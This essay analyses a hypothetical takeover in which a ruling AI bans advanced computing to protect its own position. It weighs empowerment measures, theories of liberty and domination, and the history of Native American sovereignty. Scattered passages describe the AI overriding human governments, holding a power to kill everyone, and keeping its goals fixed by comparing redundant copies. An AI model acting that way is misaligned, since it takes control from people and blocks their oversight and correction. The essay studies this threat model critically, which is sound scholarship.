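Empowerment counts every option equally, whether or not anybody has a use for it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an AI assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment might give her wide influence over things that serve none of her goals, even when it could have let her achieve all of them. If most of the 16 options in the example are new ways of making advertisements, people lose much less from the ban than the table suggests.

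People also have to understand their options. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do. Advanced computing might be like that if people came to rely on machines they could not understand. One of the buttons might also kill everyone, which would end all later choices.

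Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid some of these problems by counting goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate the probability *V*(*g*) that she would achieve it if she tried. They then raise each probability to a power greater than one, add up the results and take the logarithm. With their preferred power of two, the measure is:

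*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. The measure squares each goal's probability, which favors reliable success, so two certain goals count for more than four goals with a 50% chance each. Heitzig and Potham also allow for human error. People who make mistakes do worse when they have too many options, so going from four options to 16 might add less power than expected from the number of options.

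The measure covers goals a person might come to have as well as her current ones, so the farmer loses some power when she can no longer build a chip factory, even if she never wanted one. This fits the ordinary idea that a locked door limits even people who don't plan to go through it. But it also means the measure doesn't show how much anyone will mind the loss.

The choice of measure matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, the goal-based measure and a third quantity in simulated environments. The three tended to rise and fall together, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the time. The figures in the example should therefore be read only as an illustration of how the loss grows.

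### Power that the AI holds but does not use

These measures also capture little about the AI's forbearance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a person's empowerment given what the AI actually does, so an AI that could flatten a city but never will removes no options from its residents. In the example, people under the ban have 15.8 bits after a century, and they would have the same number if there were no AI and the laws of physics made fast chips impossible.

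If we instead assume that the AI does the worst it can, people's empowerment is zero, because the AI could kill everyone at once. The figure of 15.8 bits describes what people can do as long as the AI holds back. Both numbers are correct, but averaging them would make no sense without some idea of how likely the AI is to change its behaviour.

Heitzig and Potham do include unused power in their calculation in one way, by modeling people as planning for the worst action that the AI has not committed itself to avoiding. The farmer might not plant an orchard for fear that the AI would seize the land, and then she would have no apples even if the AI never seized it. An AI that could make binding promises would increase her power by promising to leave orchards alone. But the final score depends on what the AI actually does, so its unused power counts only to the extent that fear of it stops people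 from trying things.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a later version of the theory, in which people adapt to what they have seen the AI do. After a century of restraint by the AI, the farmer's grandchildren might plant orchards without worrying that it will take them. Their measured power would be higher than hers, although the AI could still take every tree. Heitzig and Potham concede that their measures will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of power, and this looks like one of them.

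### Would institutions serve people better without advanced AI?

The worked example assumes that a society with advanced computing gets to choose among its new options. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and decide what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. Companies need workers and customers, for example, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, payment for labour has made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

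If AI systems did most of the work, institutions could stop needing people even if no AI seized power. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. A company that kept humans making its decisions would lose business to competitors that used AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay well off but lose influence over the economy, and a worse one, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

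People under the ban are largely safe from this. Their factories need workers and their governments need taxes, so a society without advanced AI might well answer to its members better than one where such AI is widespread. The ban also removes the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues think would make the process hard to stop, since no company or country can get ahead by replacing people with AI.

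Heitzig and Potham's way of adding up power across a population supports the same conclusion, because it gives the most weight to those who have the least. If someone loses her last choice between two goals, no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for it. A rich world in which AI left some people with no choices could therefore score lower than a poorer world under the ban.

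But rulers who need people's labour don't necessarily treat them well. Slave owners needed labour badly, which gave them a reason to stop people from leaving. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies dependent on human labour have seized property and committed genocide. They claim only that people in such societies have kept some influence, and that social systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. The ban would preserve this minimum but wouldn't guarantee people anything more.

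People might also have handled advanced AI well. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost power, and many would say the AI was doing valuable work for them. The more likely people were to keep control of such systems, the more they lose from the ban.

This argument doesn't apply to the ruling AI. People are protected from their own governments because those governments depend on them as workers and taxpayers, but the AI needs neither. People could have more influence over their parliaments than they would in a world full of AI and still have no influence over the ruling AI, which could abolish those parliaments.

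### Do individuals lose anything?

Some people doubt that losing influence over civilisation matters much, because hardly anyone ever had any. Most people do jobs that someone else could do about as well. Their votes almost never decide an election, and nobody asks their permission before inventing a technology that changes their lives. Most are reasonably happy anyway, because they care mainly about their families, friends and work. If distant strangers have always made the big decisions, most people may not care that an AI now makes one of them.

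This describes well how the farmer might feel, but it leaves out what she could lose. She never had a say in medical research, but she would still have benefited from a cure that now comes after her death. Also, in the base case the AI shares nothing, whereas people who argue this way tend to imagine a future in which AI systems run the economy and make everyone richer, so that people get something in exchange for their influence.

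People can also lose power as a group when no individual loses any. If a town of 1,001 people votes on whether to build a dam, and 600 are in favour, no single voter could have changed the result, so each has zero bits of empowerment over the dam. The town as a whole has one bit, because the voters together could have chosen either outcome. If an outsider then forbids the dam, each individual's empowerment stays at zero, but the town's falls from one bit to zero. The individual losses add up to zero, even though the town can no longer decide whether to build the dam.

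Heitzig and Potham calculate a population's power from individual scores, which could miss some losses of this kind. In a footnote, they mention the alternative of measuring what whole groups could achieve if they pursued goals collectively. That would measure the ban's effect better, since hardly anyone could build an advanced chip alone even without the ban.

Humanity's collective power has always been patchy. Unlike a town, humanity has never voted on where it is going. Markets, fashions and rivalries between states drive much of history, and no government controls them. But people have sometimes acted together on a very large scale. They eradicated smallpox, and they stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People under the ban could still do things like that, but they could not decide whether the world should have advanced computers, a choice that only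 large groups of people ever had.

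## Is freedom that depends on an AI's restraint still freedom?

The farmer has many options as long as the AI holds back, but none if it does the worst it can. Philosophers have long argued about a human version of her position, in which someone does as she likes only because a stronger party lets her. Some say she is free because nobody is stopping her. Others say she is not, because she still depends on permission, however generous it is.

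### Two ideas of freedom

*Negative liberty* is the absence of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* quotes the best-known account of it, in which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin asks how large an area a person or group has in which to act "without interference by other persons". Berlin was writing about people, but the idea extends easily to an AI, because an AI that wrecks a half-built chip factory interferes as deliberately as a police force would.

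*Republican liberty*, named after the Roman republic and not the American political party, requires more than the absence of interference. The philosopher Philip Pettit, its most influential modern defender, holds that a person is free only if nobody could interfere with her at will, whether or not anybody does. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, and as Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination*, they thought a slave lacked freedom no matter how much latitude the master allowed.

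The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him orders. No one interferes with the slave, but everything he does depends on his master's continued goodwill. Republican philosophers reject the idea that freedom is only the absence of interference, because it implies that a slave could become free by having a sufficiently good-natured owner.

In 1997, Pettit set out three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

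Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Power is arbitrary when its holder can choose whether to use it without having to consider what the affected people want. Even a wise ruler has arbitrary power if nothing outside the ruler's own will restrains it, so Pettit does not mean the word as a moral criticism. In later work he prefers to call such power "uncontrolled".

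The condition about control allows for interference that does not dominate. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. The friend interferes by refusing to return the key sooner, but on terms the drinker set. Republicans defend democratic law in a similar way. A speed limit restricts drivers, but it doesn't dominate them if they share control of the government that sets it.

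The "certain choices" that matter most are the *basic liberties*, such as speaking, moving house, owning things and associating with others. Pettit thinks people have enough protection in these when they pass the *eyeball test*, which means they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A defiant slave who stares his master down still fails the test, because he has good reason to be afraid.

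### The ban and everything outside it

When the AI stops the minister's chip factory, it violates liberty as both Berlin and Pettit define it. The farmer is free to plant her orchard by Berlin's standard, because nobody interferes with it, but not by Pettit's, because the AI could flatten it at will and nobody could prevent that.

All three of Pettit's conditions for domination hold in the base case. The AI can interfere with anything, nobody controls whether it does, and the choices within its reach include every basic liberty. The degree of domination depends on how much of life the power covers, how easily its holder can use it, and how important the affected choices are. The AI exceeds any slave owner on all three counts. Unlike a slave, who might escape or outlive his master, people under the ban can't expect to escape or outlive the AI.

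On Pettit's republican theory, the ban on advanced computing may be a smaller problem than the ruling AI's power to stop the activities it permits, such as farming, voting and worship. A liberty counts as basic only if everyone can exercise it at once, along with all the other basic liberties. Building an AI that could overpower everybody seems to fail that test, since one successful builder could end everyone else's liberties. A parliament that answered to its voters could therefore ban such machines without dominating anyone, though it would have a harder time justifying a ban on fast chips for weather forecasting.

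Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, although the dominating party has to know that it has the power. On this view, Tegmark's Protector God, a hidden AI, would dominate people as much as an AI that announced itself.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery. He blames *subordination*, roughly having a lower rank than another person. As Pettit reports his view, subordination can arise only between individual human beings who have a real relationship and register the difference in power. An AI that is not a person and deals with people only to enforce one rule could hardly subordinate anybody in this sense. Someone who shares Kolodny's diagnosis might find the base case less objectionable than a caste society, where people meet their superiors every day. But Kolodny also allows that being subject to "alien power"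 may be objectionable in itself, and that phrase describes the base case very well.

### Sparrow's argument about kind owners

The philosopher Robert Sparrow brings Pettit's theory to AI. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970. If computers got control, Minsky said, people might never get it back. "We would survive at their sufferance", he added, and with luck the computers might keep us as pets. (American law gives the same word to a human case, since Native American tribes keep their sovereignty at the sufferance of Congress.)

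Many people worried about this prospect have concluded that developers must make AI friendly. Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the main problem. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog can do so only as long as the owner allows it. Likewise, a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, even if he interferes only for people's good.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and then carries out their decisions, much as a civil service might. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool for this. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". This means that a government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens must be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligent AI could justify itself in this way, but citizens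 could not stop it, because it could defeat any attempt to restrain it.

Suppose the ruling AI held a referendum on the ban every ten years and always obeyed the result. People would have far more say than in the base case, and most would surely prefer this arrangement. Yet the referendums would continue only while the AI chose to hold them, so on Sparrow's account people would still lack freedom.

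An AI that is certain never to want to harm people is a harder case for Sparrow, who admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He distinguishes an AI that never will act against people from one that cannot. An AI that would succeed if it wanted to harm people still has the capacity to interfere, so they remain subject to its will. Its design would preserve their freedom only if it made the desire to harm them impossible.

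Sparrow doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that a system so limited would count as an agent. He also sees a danger in succeeding, because the AI's fixed idea of what is good for people could come to differ from their own. These are practical worries about a design that would, by his own standard, leave people free.

Sparrow's argument applies more strongly to the ruling AI, which is not particularly friendly and consults nobody. His expectation that people will pander to a powerful AI, as dogs and cats work to please their owners, applies less well. The AI in the base case gives people nothing and wants nothing they make, so flattery would be pointless. People would have more reason to be cautious than to flatter it. For example, a university might drop harmless materials research because it looked too much like chip research, in which case the AI would have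 narrowed people's lives further without doing anything.

### Would the same argument condemn God?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to the God many philosophers describe, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life at any time, and nobody could vote him out or meet him as an equal. If a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, God's goodness would not make people free. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God does not exist.

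A determined republican could accept this conclusion, but Luck expects many people to find it unattractive. He therefore questions the premise that people should want to be as free as possible.

To show why, Luck compares two futures in which humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI. In both, people come to fear other civilisations and plan to destroy or dominate them all. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and the plan succeeds. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The AI dominates people only in the second future, but that future is clearly better. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some arbitrary power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

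Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* rather than *maximal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a power that interferes only when interference is right. He is not confident that a friendly AI would be such a power.

He also answers Sparrow's doubt that an AI unable to want to harm people could be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but we still consider them agents, so such an AI might be one too. This seems right, so Sparrow's one route to freedom under a superintelligence is at least coherent.

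### Does the reply excuse a self-serving ban?

Luck does not deny that a friendly AI would dominate people, but he argues that this would not be bad if the right kind of agent did it. By his demanding standard, the agent must weigh the harm it would prevent against the freedom it would take away, and must never act against people's interests for the wrong reasons.

The ruling AI bans computing to protect its own position, so the ban could be the right policy only by accident. If people designed a system that would be safe for them, cure many of their diseases and threaten only the ruling AI's hold on a few asteroids, the AI would stop them. But it would do nothing if one country prepared to exterminate its neighbour with the weapons of the 1940s. Luck's ideal dominator would probably allow the system and prevent the extermination.

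Luck could hardly count the AI's inaction during the extermination in the second case as good judgement, even if someone defended it as respect for human freedom, because his main example of rightful interference is preventing mass destruction. He does agree that a good dominator would often hold back, and he doubts that it should stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly.

The comparison with parents doesn't help either. Parents' power usually shrinks as children grow up, and good parents use it partly to prepare them for independence. The ban has no planned end and is meant to stop people from ever growing strong enough to challenge the AI.

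So the reply does little for the base case, though it shows that domination may not be the worst available outcome. If the alternative were a race that ended with someone building a murderous AI, people might reasonably choose to live under the ban. Sparrow himself allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but the people in the base case never agreed to any such arrangement.

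### Does only the probability of interference matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account of freedom. Shnayderman's *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that they define negative freedom as the absence of interference. Carter's *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) restates their main objection, that republicans have not justified abandoning this definition.

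Carter and Kramer can still explain why a slave should worry about a kindly master. Masters change their minds, fall into debt and die, so the slave faces a serious chance of interference later. He may also be unable to combine certain actions. If the master would whip him for rudeness, he cannot both speak rudely and walk to town unharmed, even though he can do either on its own. On their view, the likelihood of interference, now or in the future, makes the slave unfree, and a master's unused power matters only as evidence of that likelihood.

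Kramer's example of a gentle giant, which Simpson describes, illustrates the difference. The giant is strong enough to do whatever he likes to the people around him, but he lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. The ruling AI is much like this giant, except that it intervenes whenever somebody starts to build a weapon that could hurt it.

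Pettit replies by separating two kinds of concern. It may be possible *that* some agent will one day gain power over a person, and she should worry about this in proportion to how likely it is. But if it is already possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with her at will, she has a further complaint, however unlikely the interference is, because she is living under that agent's power now.

In the base case, the ruling AI already exists, while a dangerous rival AI only might. The ban could therefore make people safer and leave them just as dominated. Suppose that without the ruling AI they would face a 20% chance each century of building a system that destroyed them, and that under it the chance of disaster from any source is 5%. On Carter and Kramer's view, that reduction could give them more freedom than the ban takes away. Pettit could agree that people were safer and still say the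 ruling AI had become their master.

*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) takes the middle position that domination affects the quality of freedom but not its quantity. The farmer might be as free to plant her orchard as she was before the AI took power, but her freedom could be worth less to her, perhaps because she can't rely on it in the same way.

The argument is partly about words. Simpson points out that "She will not interfere, but she could" and "She could interfere, but she will not" describe the same facts but suggest opposite verdicts. One person may care about her own safety and another about whether she answers to a master, and these concerns don't contradict each other.

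### Is everyone dominated anyway?

Simpson raises a different objection. He takes Pettit's definition as given and tries to show that nobody could ever be free by it. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. One is ready to attack, but the other two are too kind to join in, so the slave depends on their kindness. If the first master becomes kind as well, the slave is safer, but he still depends on his masters' goodwill and still has reason to stay on good terms with them. If one master's goodwill wouldn't make a slave free, it is hard to see why the goodwill of three should.

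Everyone is in this slave's position, because any person's neighbours could overpower her if enough of them joined forces. The police could protect her, but then the state has power over her. Pettit relies on the people to control the state, if necessary by revolution. Simpson argues that a people strong enough to do that is also strong enough to crush any individual. He concludes that republican freedom is impossible, because either the state or the people will dominate each citizen.

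In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Frank Lovett and Pettit answer that a crowd that could come together to attack someone does not yet have the power to do it. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her together, but even two who both wanted to would need to know of each other's wish and share a plan. In a healthy society, looking for a partner in such a crime is dangerous. Until two people overcome these obstacles, they do not dominate her, though they might come to.

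They contrast her with a Black customer who walks into a café full of white racists in the early twentieth-century American South. Everyone there knows that if one of them orders the customer out, the rest will help. That group can act whenever it likes, so it dominates the customer even if nobody speaks.

This reply answers much of Simpson's objection, but it makes freedom depend on how hard it is for enemies to find each other, which may be a matter of degree. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters in close contact might organise so easily that the slave has good reason to fear them even before they dominate him. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible but finds its requirement of protection too vague to say for certain.

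The ruling AI doesn't face the difficulties that the jogger's neighbours do, because it needs no partner and knows what it can do. If Lovett and Pettit are right, most people today have some republican freedom, and the AI takes it away. If Simpson is right, people never had any, and the AI only adds one more master. Even then, its power would be unusually complete, because people have nobody to turn to against it, while a person threatened by one group of neighbours can often turn to another.

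Simpson's conclusion could be more helpful to the AI's defenders. He thinks that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's good character, because no institution can protect everyone from everyone. Perhaps people could then be free under an AI with a good enough character. But by good character Simpson means sympathy or moral commitment strong enough to resist temptation, and he doubts that indifference would restrain human beings. Indifference might restrain an AI, but only while the AI wanted nothing that people had.

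### How long would the restraint last?

If there is a constant chance *p* each year that the AI ends the arrangement, whether by taking over human governments or by killing everyone, the chance that the arrangement survives *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With *p* at 0.1%, it would last a thousand years on average, but would have only about a 37% chance of lasting that long.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
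|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A risk that hardly matters to one generation can thus be almost certain to destroy the arrangement eventually. With *p* at 0.1%, the farmer has about a 95% chance of living another fifty years without a reversal, and may reasonably worry more about heart disease. But a society that hopes to last ten thousand years would almost certainly face a reversal in that time.

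But *p* could fall over time. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the arrangement would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever, because the risks across all centuries would add up to a finite amount. Long-term survival requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, even if it never reaches zero.

People might also learn that the risk had been low all along. Suppose they start out thinking *p* is equally likely to be zero or 1%. If *p* is 1%, the AI has only about a 5% chance of holding back for 300 years, so if it does hold back that long, people should be about 95% confident that *p* is zero. But their confidence would be justified only for conditions like the ones during those 300 years. They would still know little about what the AI would do if it ran short of something that Earth had.

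### Could the risk fall towards zero?

Human rulers are unreliable partly because they die and their successors want different things. An AI could avoid this problem. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals without loss. Institutions built from such systems could then pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument doesn't show that any particular AI would do this.

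Digital copying makes the claim plausible. Suppose each copy of an AI's goals has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted each year. The AI could keep three copies in different places, compare them every year and restore any copy that differed from the other two. It would lose its goals only if at least two copies were corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted, and the chance falls to about one in a hundred million. An AI with the resources of a solar system could keep far more than five copies.

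This arithmetic assumes the copies fail independently. If they all had the same flaw, or all drew the same mistaken conclusion from a new discovery, comparing them would not reveal the error. If the AI needed to build more capable successors, it would also have to make sure they shared its goals. An AI clever enough to rule the world may be able to do this, but nobody has shown that it could.

An AI's stable goals don't guarantee stable behaviour. If it leaves people alone because it values their independence, preserving its goals also preserves its restraint. But if it does so because interfering isn't worth the trouble, the same goals could lead it to interfere if interfering became worthwhile. For example, it might want Earth's metals after using up what was easier to reach, or tighten the ban on advanced computing as training methods improved. Perfectly stable goals could even make things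 worse, because an AI that didn't already care about people could never come to care about them.

So *p* could plausibly become very small if the AI's goals included human self-government. In the base case, nobody knows why the AI holds back, so there is no good basis for assuming that *p* would become very small.

### What remains if the risk is zero?

If *p* is exactly zero, the AI will enforce the ban forever and never do anything else to anyone. On Carter and Kramer's view, people would then have no reason to fear its unused power or complain about future interference outside the ban. They could still complain about the ban itself, because the AI would stop the minister from building his factory.

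The republican objection still applies in full if *p* is zero only because the AI will never want to interfere. The farmer still plants only with the AI's permission, even though the AI will never withdraw it. Republicans use the example of the kindly master to argue that goodwill does not make people free, and that argument applies even when the goodwill is perfectly reliable.

Whether the AI dominates people depends partly on why it never interferes. Under Pettit's theory, an inner obstacle can remove someone's power to interfere if it makes them unable to act, and Simpson notes that Pettit's example is a phobia. Someone too terrified of water to enter it has no real power to attack a swimmer. An AI similarly unable to harm people would not dominate them, at least outside the ban.

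The goal-preserving AI with its many copies probably doesn't count as unable to change. A person with a phobia cannot simply decide to be rid of it, but this AI keeps its goals because it wants to, and it might be able to rewrite them if it chose. Its restraint would last, but only because the AI kept choosing it. To remove the domination, people would need an AI that truly could not give up its restraint, or safeguards they could use against its will.

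The complaint that survives at *p* = 0 is easier to see in the minister's case than in the farmer's. The farmer's life would go exactly as it would if the AI had no power over her orchard. It is hard to name anything she has lost, so many readers will feel that such a complaint can't be very serious. But the AI does interfere with the minister. He might have excellent evidence that his chips would be used only to forecast storms. A government answerable to its citizens would have to hear that evidence, and voters could replace it if it refused. The AI doesn't have to listen, and a guarantee that it will never do anything worse gives him no way to make it listen.

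## What do reservations, protected tribes and zoos show?

Writers who imagine life after an AI takeover often compare it to a Native American reservation, an uncontacted tribe or a zoo, usually in passing. In all three, a stronger party can do what it likes with a weaker one. But the Menominee of Wisconsin could lobby Congress, the people of North Sentinel Island may not know that India exists, and a giraffe in a zoo cannot leave its enclosure, so the comparisons support different conclusions about the base case.

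### Self-government at the pleasure of Congress

The legal position of Native American nations goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1831 decision in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*. The Cherokees had a written constitution with three branches of government, and they had courts, schools and a code of laws. In 1828 and 1829, Georgia passed acts that extended its laws over Cherokee territory and annulled all Cherokee laws. A Cherokee officer who carried out a death sentence under Cherokee law could now be hanged for murder. The United States had promised by treaty to protect the Cherokees, but the president told them he had no power to protect them against Georgia.

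The Cherokees could bring their case directly to the Supreme Court only if they were a foreign state. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that they were a state of some kind, but he thought tribes inside the borders of the United States were better described as "domestic dependent nations". He compared them to a ward with a guardian. The Court therefore refused to hear the case. A year later, in a case brought by a missionary, it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but nobody enforced the ruling. By the end of the decade, soldiers had driven most of the Cherokees west on the Trail of Tears.

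The land at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) seemed better protected. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes could not give up shared land unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892, federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to surrender most of the reservation. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 81% had apparently signed. But a payment roll from early 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which lowers the share to 71%. The tribes also said that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre when the agreement gave them about a dollar. Congress approved the deal anyway in 1900, by adding it to a bill about a reservation in Idaho, and the government opened some two million acres to settlers.

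Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued and lost. The justices declined to consider the fraud or the missing signatures, because Congress had the power to break a treaty with a tribe. Courts had to presume that Congress acted in good faith and could not examine its motives. The tribes would have to ask Congress to remedy any harm it had done them.

Later justices kept this power but explained it more carefully. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Wheeler* (1978) concerned a Navajo man who had pleaded guilty in a tribal court and then faced a federal charge over the same incident. If the tribal court's power had come from the federal government, the second prosecution would have meant trying him twice for one offence. The justices allowed it, reasoning that tribes governed themselves before Europeans arrived and have never surrendered all of that power. Tribal sovereignty therefore did not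 come from Congress, but it exists "only at the sufferance of Congress". Congress can remove it entirely, though tribes keep their existing powers until it acts.

Similarly, people's authority to run their own towns under the ban would not come from the AI, just as the Navajo court's authority did not come from Congress. But they would keep it only until the AI decided otherwise.

Congress can also use its power in ways that tribes want. In 1978, it passed a law directing state courts to place Native children with relatives, their own tribe or other Native families where possible, because public and private agencies had removed so many from their homes. Texas and several families challenged the law, and 497 tribes joined a brief defending it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). The majority called Congress's power over tribes "muscular" but not absolute, and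 admitted that the Court had long said there were limits without identifying them. Justice Clarence Thomas (2023) dissented, writing that he had found no constitutional basis for such a sweeping power.

So nearly 500 tribes were defending a law that rested on the same power used to take Lone Wolf's land. People who cannot remove a stronger party's power may still care a great deal about how that party uses it, even if good use does not end domination as Pettit defines it.

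Congress also once prohibited the sale of alcohol to Native Americans on tribal land, a ban similar in some ways to the one on advanced computing. The U.S. Supreme Court cites rulings from 1866 and 1916 that upheld such laws. In 1953, Congress largely left the matter to tribes and states. The alcohol ban was insulting, but it did far less to make tribes powerless than Congress's ability to take their land.

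### The Menominee lose their government and win it back

The Menominee owned a large forest and a sawmill in Wisconsin. According to a chronology by the Menominee Tribe, they won $8.5 million from the federal government in 1951 because officials had mismanaged both. They then asked Congress to pay each member $1,500 from the money. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah added the condition that the tribe first accept *termination*, the end of federal supervision and of its legal status as a tribe.

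Termination was becoming national policy. Herzberg (1978) writes in *The Menominee Indians* that its supporters talked of freeing Native Americans and making them equal, while their understated goal was to force tribes to assimilate. A 1953 congressional resolution named the Menominee as one of six tribes to terminate immediately.

Watkins visited the reservation that June. At a meeting there, people voted 169 to 5, by a show of hands, for termination in principle. According to the tribe's chronology, they thought this was the only way to get their own money, and nobody knew what termination meant. The voters were about 5% of the tribe's 3,200 members, but Watkins told Congress that the tribe had agreed. The Menominee called another council and rejected termination unanimously. President Eisenhower signed the Menominee Termination Act anyway, on 17 June 1954.

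Termination took effect on 30 April 1961. The reservation became a county of Wisconsin, and a new company, Menominee Enterprises, took over the forest and the sawmill. The Menominee had chosen this plan because it kept their land in one piece, while the alternatives included turning it into a national or state forest. But the land was now taxable, and the company soon got into financial trouble. The Wisconsin Historical Society records that the hospital closed and the sawmill laid off workers. Ada Deer, who later led the campaign to reverse termination, calls it "a cultural, economic, political disaster" and recalls in an account published by the Newberry Library that people could no longer get scholarships.

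The company then joined a developer in building dams to create a large lake, and sold lots on its shore. This threatened the land the Menominee had tried to keep together. A petition with 789 signatures had already failed to persuade President Johnson in 1964. But in 1968, the Supreme Court ruled that termination had not ended the tribe's treaty rights to hunt and fish.

In 1970, members founded a group called DRUMS to stop the sales and restore the reservation. They demonstrated at the lake and marched 220 miles to the state capital. They also collected shareholders' proxy votes to win control of the company, as another Newberry Library account describes. A judge halted the land sales in 1972, and Deer moved to Washington to lobby for a new law. The House of Representatives passed it by 404 votes to 3, and President Nixon signed the Menominee Restoration Act on 22 December 1973.

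The land returned to federal trust in 1975. The government acknowledged in a Bureau of Indian Affairs press release, *Menominee Land Restored to Reservation Status* (1975), that termination had been disastrous for the tribe. Deer said the new arrangement gave the Menominee "Federal protection without Federal domination". They adopted a new constitution in 1976 and opened their own clinic in 1977. The tribe now has 8,551 members.

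Pettit would probably disagree with Deer about domination, since the Congress that restored the tribe could terminate it again. But after termination ended federal supervision, the Menominee campaigned for years to bring it back. Termination had also taken away their government and hospital and put their land at risk. They preferred self-government that Congress could end to no tribal government at all.

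### Is dependent self-government worth having?

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt founded the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development in the 1980s to find out why some reservations prospered while others with similar resources stayed poor. Their main answer is that tribes do better when they make the important decisions themselves and have institutions capable of making them well. A 1975 law let tribes take over programmes from federal officials, which allowed researchers to compare tribal and federal management.

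In a 1994 study from the project, Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves looked at 75 tribes with valuable forests. Where tribal staff had taken over more of the forestry work from federal staff, workers were more productive and the timber sold for higher prices. In *Sovereignty and Nation-Building* (1998), Cornell and Kalt compared 67 tribes and found that those with independent courts had unemployment about five percentage points lower, after allowing for other differences.

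Jonathan Taylor and Kalt later compared the censuses of 1990 and 2000. After inflation, income per person grew by 11% in the United States as a whole, but by 21% on reservations without casinos and 36% on reservations with them. People on reservations still had less than half the national average income. At those rates, a reservation without a casino that started at half the national average would take about eighty years to catch up.

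None of this evidence comes from experiments, so the tribes that took over their forests and set up independent courts may have had better leaders and might have done well anyway. Incomes can also grow quickly because they start low or because federal spending rises. The forestry study is more convincing than the census figures because it compares people doing the same kind of work under different managers. It would still be surprising if control made no difference, given how badly federal officials had managed the Menominee forest.

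The evidence suggests that self-government can improve people's lives even when someone else could end it, since Congress kept its full power over tribes throughout the period that Cornell and Kalt studied. In the terms used for the base case, people's power-to can grow a good deal while domination stays the same. The evidence does not show that people would manage their affairs better than the ruling AI could, because an AI might be far more competent than the federal officials whom tribes replaced.

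### Where the reservation comparison breaks down

The claim that an AI would put humanity on a reservation evokes a history that is not part of the base case. The United States acquired most of its territory from Native nations through war, pressure and treaties that it often broke. It moved whole peoples to places they had not chosen and sent many of their children to schools meant to erase their languages. Much of the poverty on reservations comes from this history, so it is not evidence that people under the ban, who keep their land and most of their industry, would be poor.

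The reasons for holding back also differ. The United States wanted land, and its restraint tended to fail when settlers wanted land that a tribe still had. The AI has no use for people's land. If that changed, the history of reservations would be a much better guide, and it would suggest that the AI's restraint might fail too.

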